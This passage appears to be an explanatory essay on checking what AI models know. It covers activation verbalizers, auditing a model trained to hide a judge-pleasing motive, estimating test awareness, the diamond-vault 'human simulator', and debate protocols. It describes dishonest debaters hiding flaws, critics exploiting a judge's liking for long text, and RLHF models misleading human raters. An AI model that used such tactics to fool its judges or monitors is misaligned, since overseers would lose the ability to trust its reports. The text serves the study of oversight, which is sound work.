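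The researchers also edited a description to see whether the target's behaviour would change to match. Opus 4.6 was about to finish a couplet with "rabbit", and the description mentioned rabbits. The researchers changed the rabbits to mice, ran both versions through the reconstructor and added the difference between the two outputs to the target's activations. The model then ended the line with "mouse" or "house" about half the time. As with other interventions, this shows that the description captured something the model uses, but not that every sentence in it is right.

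In the main auditing test, researchers trained a variant of Claude Haiku 3.5 to please the automated judges that score AI answers and to hide this motive. An AI auditor then had to find it. *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), Anthropic's summary for general readers, reports that the auditor succeeded 12% to 15% of the time when it could read the descriptions but not the training data that had planted the motive. Without the descriptions, it succeeded less than 3% of the time.

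The verbalizer in this test started as a copy of the misaligned model, so it had already learned about the biased judges. That may not matter to an auditor, since the target model had learned the same information. But Li and colleagues' experiments show that a verbalizer can draw its answers from its own training instead of the activations it is given, so its success in the test doesn't establish that it translated the activations correctly.

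Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also used the descriptions to estimate how often Opus 4.6 suspects, without saying so, that it is being tested. Signs of suspicion appeared in 16% of transcripts from a test of destructive behaviour while coding, and in less than 1% of conversations with real users. The model's actual belief can't be observed, so they checked whether the estimates moved in the expected direction. The rate was generally higher on tests than in real use, and it stayed the same or fell when they rewrote the prompts to be more realistic. It rose when they pushed the model's activations towards "this is a test" and fell when they pushed them away from it.

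A verbalizer that recovered the text and judged whether it looked like a test would also produce the first two results. The third is stronger evidence because the prompts stayed the same and only the activations changed.

Later tests have used verbalizers that could not have learned the secret in training. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes applying verbalizers trained on four ordinary models, unchanged, to Taboo versions of those models. In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) gave the verbalizer the difference between a Taboo model's activations and the original model's, and it recovered the secret word for most of the models. When both models read the same text, subtracting one set of activations from the other should remove most of what comes from the text.

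That precaution matters because Taboo models give hints. A verbalizer that recovers "it shines at night and changes shape" from the activations could infer "moon" from that hint without finding the word in the target.

*Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) proposes a test that doesn't depend on a planted secret. The target reads English essays by people with nine different native languages. Information about the writer's native language would help it predict the next word, but its training as an assistant probably never taught it to state that language. The checker knows the answer for every essay, and guessing would be right about 11% of the time if the languages were equally common. Because the essays themselves contain clues to the language, a verbalizer would have to identify it more accurately than a model that reads only the text.

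## Cross-examining the translator

If a translator answers in sentences, a checker can question it the way a lawyer questions a witness they doubt. The checker can ask for details, especially ones that someone can verify, and compare them with what the translator said on other occasions. The checker can also run many identical copies of the translator, each of which sees only what the checker shows it.

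To *cross-examine* a translator, the checker asks the question they care about, then asks what else people would observe if the answer were true. They put the same questions to copies of the translator that have not seen the earlier answers, so that no copy can adjust its answers to match another's. They then penalise the translator for every contradiction between copies and every failed prediction.

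The choice of penalty matters when the translator gives probabilities. Barnes and Christiano point out in *Debate update* (2020) that if something happens 98% of the time, a translator that claims to be 99.99% certain will look better than an honest one on 98 occasions out of 100. They recommend a logarithmic penalty. If the penalty is −ln p, where p is the probability the translator gave to what happened, the average penalty is 0.098 for the honest translator and 0.184 for the overconfident one.

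### An exchange in the vault

Take the theft behind the screen again, where the camera keeps showing a diamond. Suppose that the diamond weighs 200 grams and that the pedestal contains a scale, which the robber doesn't know about and whose reading is not part of the footage. A direct translator and a human simulator would answer the checker's questions like this:

| Question | Direct translator | Human simulator | Can the checker tell who is right? |
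|---|---|---|---|
| Is the diamond on the pedestal? | no | yes | no |
| What will the camera show in an hour? | a diamond | a diamond | yes, both are |
| Did anyone enter the room? | yes | no | no |
| Asked of a fresh copy: is the pedestal empty? | yes | no | no, each agrees with its first answer |
| What does the scale read? | 0 grams | 200 grams | yes, the translator is |

The simulator easily passes the first four questions. Its copies agree because they all apply the same model of human beliefs to the same footage, and its forecast of the footage comes from the predictor. The simulator fails the question about the scale because a person who sees a diamond expects it to weigh something.

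A better simulator could infer from the predictor's state that the scale will read 0. If the checker asks one copy about the scale and then about the diamond, that copy can infer that a person who had heard "0 grams" would think the diamond was gone, and answer accordingly. But if the checker puts each question to a separate copy, one answers that the diamond is there and the other that the scale reads 0. To avoid the contradiction, every copy would have to consider every test the checker might run before answering. It would then report the theft whenever an available test would reveal it.

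Cross-examination can therefore push a simulator towards true answers about anything the checkers could find out for themselves. But if the robber leaves a 200-gram fake that passes all the checkers' tests, the simulator's answers are still consistent with one another and with every observation.

People want the translator to reject a bad plan before the vault carries it out, but the scale gives no reading for a plan the vault never carries out. The checkers can run some suspicious plans with a worthless stone on the pedestal, but this tests the translator only on the plans they choose to run.

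### Two debaters and a judge

The checker in the vault had to think of using the scale. An opponent who knew as much as the translator could suggest better questions, which is the idea behind *debate*. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed it in *AI safety via debate* (2018). Two equally capable AI systems argue for different answers to a question, a human judge picks a winner, and training rewards the winner. The hope is that refuting a lie is easier than telling a convincing one.

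The 2018 paper supports the hope with a theorem in which the judge is an algorithm that runs in polynomial time. Alone, this judge can decide the questions in P, and if one debater gives it a certificate, it can decide those in NP. If two debaters play perfectly and take turns for a number of rounds polynomial in the length of the question, the judge can decide every question in *PSPACE*. PSPACE contains every question a computer can answer with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. Computer scientists believe it is much larger than NP.

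Suppose, for example, that a program runs for 1,048,576 steps and the dishonest debater lies about its final state. The honest debater asks for the state at the midpoint, step 524,288. Since the final state is wrong, at least one half of the claimed computation contains an error. The honest debater picks a half with an error and asks for the state at its midpoint. After 20 rounds they disagree about a single step, which the judge can check.

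The honest debater has to know the correct state at every midpoint, so it must have run the whole program. That is easy for a million steps and impossible in practice for 2²⁰⁰, but the theorem allows the debaters unlimited computation. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) presents versions in which the honest debater needs only polynomially many steps, even against a dishonest debater that uses exponentially many.

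### Questioning a copy that doesn't know what comes next

In 2019, a team at OpenAI tried debate with people in every role. The questions came from *Thinking Physics*, a book of short, tricky problems, such as whether the water level changes when an ice cube containing an air bubble melts. The team wanted judges to find the right answer more than 90% of the time after at most ten minutes. Barnes, Christiano and colleagues explain in *Writeup* that free-form debates didn't work reliably, even with smart judges who spent about an hour on them. Dishonest debaters ignored questions, pretended to misunderstand them and moved the discussion away from their weak points.

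The team then made the debaters choose one disputed claim at a time and argue only about that claim in the next round. Arguments could be at most 250 characters long. Dishonest debaters began to exploit ambiguity. For example, a debater claims that there are five primes up to 10, although there are four (2, 3, 5 and 7). They support this by claiming that there are three primes up to 5 and two between 5 and 10. If the opponent attacks the second claim, the debater says that "between" includes 5, so the two primes are 5 and 7. If the opponent says that the claims don't add up to five primes, the debater says that "between" excludes 5.

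Here the opponent could just ask what "between" means. In the physics debates, a phrase like "the displacement due to the iceberg" had several reasonable meanings, and explaining them all took more text than the judge could read.

The team addressed this with a cross-examination rule. A debater can question a copy of the opponent taken just after it made a claim, before it had seen any attack on that claim. The debater can ask roughly ten times and show the judge whichever answer helps most. In the example, the copy has to say whether "between 5 and 10" includes 5 without seeing the objection that will follow. If it says no, there is only one prime in the range and the second claim is false. If it says yes, 5 counts twice and the total is wrong. If different copies give different answers, the debater shows the judge both.

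In theory, the rule extends debate from PSPACE to NEXP, a class that includes questions whose certificates are exponentially long. It does so for the same reason that proofs with two provers who cannot communicate reach NEXP. The proof assumes that the debaters are copies of each other, so each knows how the other would answer.

The rule is useful for translations because ambiguity can hide a mistranslation. When a reporter answers that "the diamond" is on the pedestal, the checker can ask a copy of the reporter whether that means the stone that was there yesterday or whatever the camera shows. A reporter that switches between the two meanings will eventually contradict itself. A human simulator won't switch, because it always describes yesterday's stone as a person would.

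### One false claim among a thousand

The rule did not solve a problem that Barnes and Christiano call *obfuscated arguments*, in which a dishonest debater makes a long argument that contains a mistake, and neither debater knows where the mistake is.

They illustrate this with RSA-2048, a published 617-digit number that is the product of two large primes. Nobody has publicly announced the primes. The honest debater says the number has smaller prime factors, and supports this with a test that detects such numbers without finding the factors, and a proof that the test works.

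The dishonest debater says the number is prime. They divide the possible values of the smaller factor into ranges and claim that each range contains no factor. Barnes and Christiano use two ranges, but there could be a thousand. Exactly one of the thousand claims would then be false, and the honest debater would know this but would have to factor the number to say which.

The judge can't check a thousand claims about numbers this large. If one of them is false and the debate settles ten chosen at random, there is a 99% chance that all ten are true. The honest debater says the dishonest debater's proof contains a mistake but doesn't know where, and the dishonest debater says the same about the honest debater's proof. In both cases, the judge sees a long argument, an opponent who says something in it is wrong, and no error in the parts anyone has examined.

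Barnes and Christiano don't think this example would fool a judge, because the honest debater could explain that factoring is hard, so failing to find a factor means little. They found arguments that were harder to dismiss for every physics question they had been studying. To build such an argument, a debater chooses many claims that are each probably true if the answer is right and about 50% likely to be true if it is wrong, then argues that each one supports the answer. If the answer is wrong, about half of the claims will be false, but an opponent who can't tell which ones are false can't refute them.

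They conclude that when both sides of a debate have limited computing power, people can trust only claims in a class called *MA*. One debater alone could establish any such claim by writing out a whole proof for a checker to verify using random sampling, so debate would add little to an ordinary proof.

This problem is worst when the debaters and the judge use different concepts, which is also when people need a translation. An expert can be justifiably 90% sure of something without being able to give an argument that a layperson could follow step by step. Similarly, a debater with the predictor's knowledge might be certain that the diamond is gone, while its opponent could argue in human terms that each of the vault's 10,000 components worked normally. If the debater's reasons have nothing to do with individual components, it may not know which claim to challenge.

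### Estimating instead of finding the flaw

Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras replied in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025). In their protocol, one debater, the *prover*, breaks the question into smaller claims. The other, the *estimator*, says how likely each claim is to be true, but doesn't have to find the false one. The prover then disputes one of the estimates, and the next round is about that claim.

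In the RSA example, the estimator knows that one of the thousand claims is false but not which, so it gives each a probability of 99.9%. The prover can win only by showing that an estimate is wrong, but it doesn't know which claim is false either, so the flaw no longer helps it. If the prover hides a flaw again in the next round, the estimator's probability will be off by at most 1/q², where q is the number of smaller claims. For a thousand claims, that is one in a million.

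The guarantee requires the debaters to have comparable computing power. It also requires the argument to be *stable*, meaning that small changes in the probabilities of the smaller claims don't change the conclusion much. The thousand ranges fail this condition. If every claim is certain, so is the conclusion, but if the claims are independent and each is 99.9% likely, the chance that all are true is 37%.

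Excluding unstable arguments stops the dishonest debater but may also exclude honest arguments. Barnes and Christiano found that honest arguments in physics could also be long, with many steps that all had to be right. In their examples, the judge often had to be at least 99% confident about a single step to favour the honest side. Nobody knows how many true claims about a network's internal state can be supported by a stable argument.

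### Experiments with judges

In most debate experiments, the researchers know the right answer and measure how often a judge finds it. They usually compare debate with *consultancy*, in which a single AI system argues for one answer, right or wrong. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) summarise the earlier results in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*. Short debates did not help judges in 2022. In 2023 and 2024, debate worked better than consultancy when the debaters could read a text that the judge couldn't see. In the 2024 experiments where nothing was hidden, debate did not consistently beat letting the judge answer directly.

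In their own experiment, 507 people judged claims about ten unfamiliar topics in science and technology, such as mirror life. One copy of Claude Opus 4.5 argued for a true statement and another for a false one, with three turns of up to 100 words each. The researchers chose the participants so that about half began with a false belief about the general topic. Debate raised accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while consultancy left it about the same (51.3% before and 48.8% after).

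The improvement is statistically significant, but the final accuracy is low. The percentages match 38 and then 53 right answers from 92 people, and 92 people guessing at random would get 53 or more right about 9% of the time. The judges also began below 50%, so a debate that only made them doubt their first answers would have raised their score. Combining several judges' votes, weighted by their confidence, worked better, raising accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%. Letting judges discuss the debate with each other did not help.

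*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) reports a similar pattern for claims about COVID-19, where debate improved people's accuracy by 6.9% and consultancy reduced it by 1.3%. With debate, AI judges that imitated people with particular backgrounds and beliefs reached 78.5% accuracy, compared with 70.1% for human judges. Carro and colleagues found no such advantage. When the models had no instructions about prior beliefs, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.8% to 90.4% but lowered Claude Sonnet 4's from 85.3% to 78.9%, though that drop could be due to chance.

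How judges reach their verdicts may matter as much as the format. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026) studied debates in which one side's case included a cognitive bias. Of the 8 judges who decided by looking for inconsistencies, 2 sided with the biased debater, compared with 119 of the other 188. Eight judges are too few to be conclusive, but the result favours a procedure that directs judges' attention to contradictions. A translator that is usually right creates a further difficulty. *Confirmation bias* (2025) reports that it is hard to give useful help to people who have seen an answer from an AI system they know is usually right.

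When the judge is a weaker AI model, there is better evidence about when an opponent helps. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, had one model write programs or solve visual puzzles and a critic agree or disagree with each answer. In three of their five pairs of models, the judge gave better verdicts with the critic than with a defender alone, approving 7.3 to 10 percentage points fewer wrong answers. The critic helped when it was better than the judge at spotting wrong answers and the judge checked its objections instead of just summarising them. Neither condition held in the other two pairs. Rebuttals after the critic's opening statement made no measurable difference.

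The judge should check the critic's objections, which is easy for code because the critic can supply an input that makes the program fail. In the vault, an objection that the diamond is gone needs similar evidence, such as a reading from the scale.

Critics can also learn to fool the judge. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind trained a model on mathematics problems, with a weaker model as the judge. When the judge saw only the solutions, the model learned to exploit the judge's mistakes, and accuracy declined while the reward kept rising. Training a critic alongside the model prevented most of this. Peak accuracy was 74.7% with the critic, 72.6% without it, and 77.3% when the model was trained on the correct answers.

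In preliminary runs, though, the critic wrote longer and longer objections and won almost every time, because the judge preferred long texts. The researchers stopped this by limiting objections to 150 words. They think debate training probably leads to hacking the judge by default, and they admit that a word limit can also prevent a critic from explaining itself properly.

### How often people approve wrong answers

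A translator trained on human approval faces judges whose mistakes it can learn to exploit. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tried to measure this. RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, rewards a model for answers that people approve of, usually as predicted by a second model. They recruited 35 people to judge answers about long passages in three minutes each, and 10 students to judge programs in ten minutes each. For questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, these are the shares of wrong answers that people approved:

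| Task and source of reward | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, careful human ratings | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading, votes by chatbot users | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, passing the two simplest tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Training barely improved the answers. In one programming example, the trained model's program passed every test the human judge wrote but only 26.8% of the full set. The untrained model's program passed 58.3% of the full set, and its error was easier to find.

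In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (2026), Chandna, Fluri and Carroll reported major bugs in the original paper's code. They say the bugs made the training unrealistic and highly prone to reward hacking, and may explain a significant portion of the results. When they corrected one of the experiments, they found no evidence for the original claim. They don't dispute that training on human approval gives models an incentive to mislead.

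The increases in the table are therefore poor evidence of what ordinary training does. The figures from before training don't have this problem, and they are already high. People who had a few minutes and were paid more for correct judgements still approved 30% to 47% of the wrong answers. They could see the whole passage or program, but they would not be able to see all of a predictor's knowledge.

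### Debaters who know less than the predictor

Christiano and colleagues argued in 2021 that debate would not solve the problem even if all its other difficulties were resolved. Debate would teach people in steps they can follow, which, like AI-assisted science, might take far more computation than training the predictor did. With a similar amount of computation, the debaters might know less than the predictor. If the vault's planner found an attack that relied on physics the debaters didn't know, both could honestly agree that the diamond was safe.

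The best reply is that the debaters can examine the existing predictor instead of rediscovering the physics. One debater could propose a dictionary from the predictor's activations to human concepts, and the other could look for an entry that fails. A computer could then settle many of their disputes, such as what value an activation takes in a given scenario or what the predictor forecasts after someone changes that activation. Christiano and colleagues themselves mentioned a tree of debates as one way to carry out the procedure they wanted for recognising a correct correspondence.

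However, the debaters would still have to persuade the judge that an activation stands for the diamond itself and not for what people will believe about it. A computer can't settle that by reading off the activation. The dictionary may be very long, with one wrong entry that neither debater can find. A prover-estimator debate might tolerate a few such errors if the conclusion depended only slightly on each entry, but the answer to "Is the diamond there?" could depend almost entirely on a single entry.
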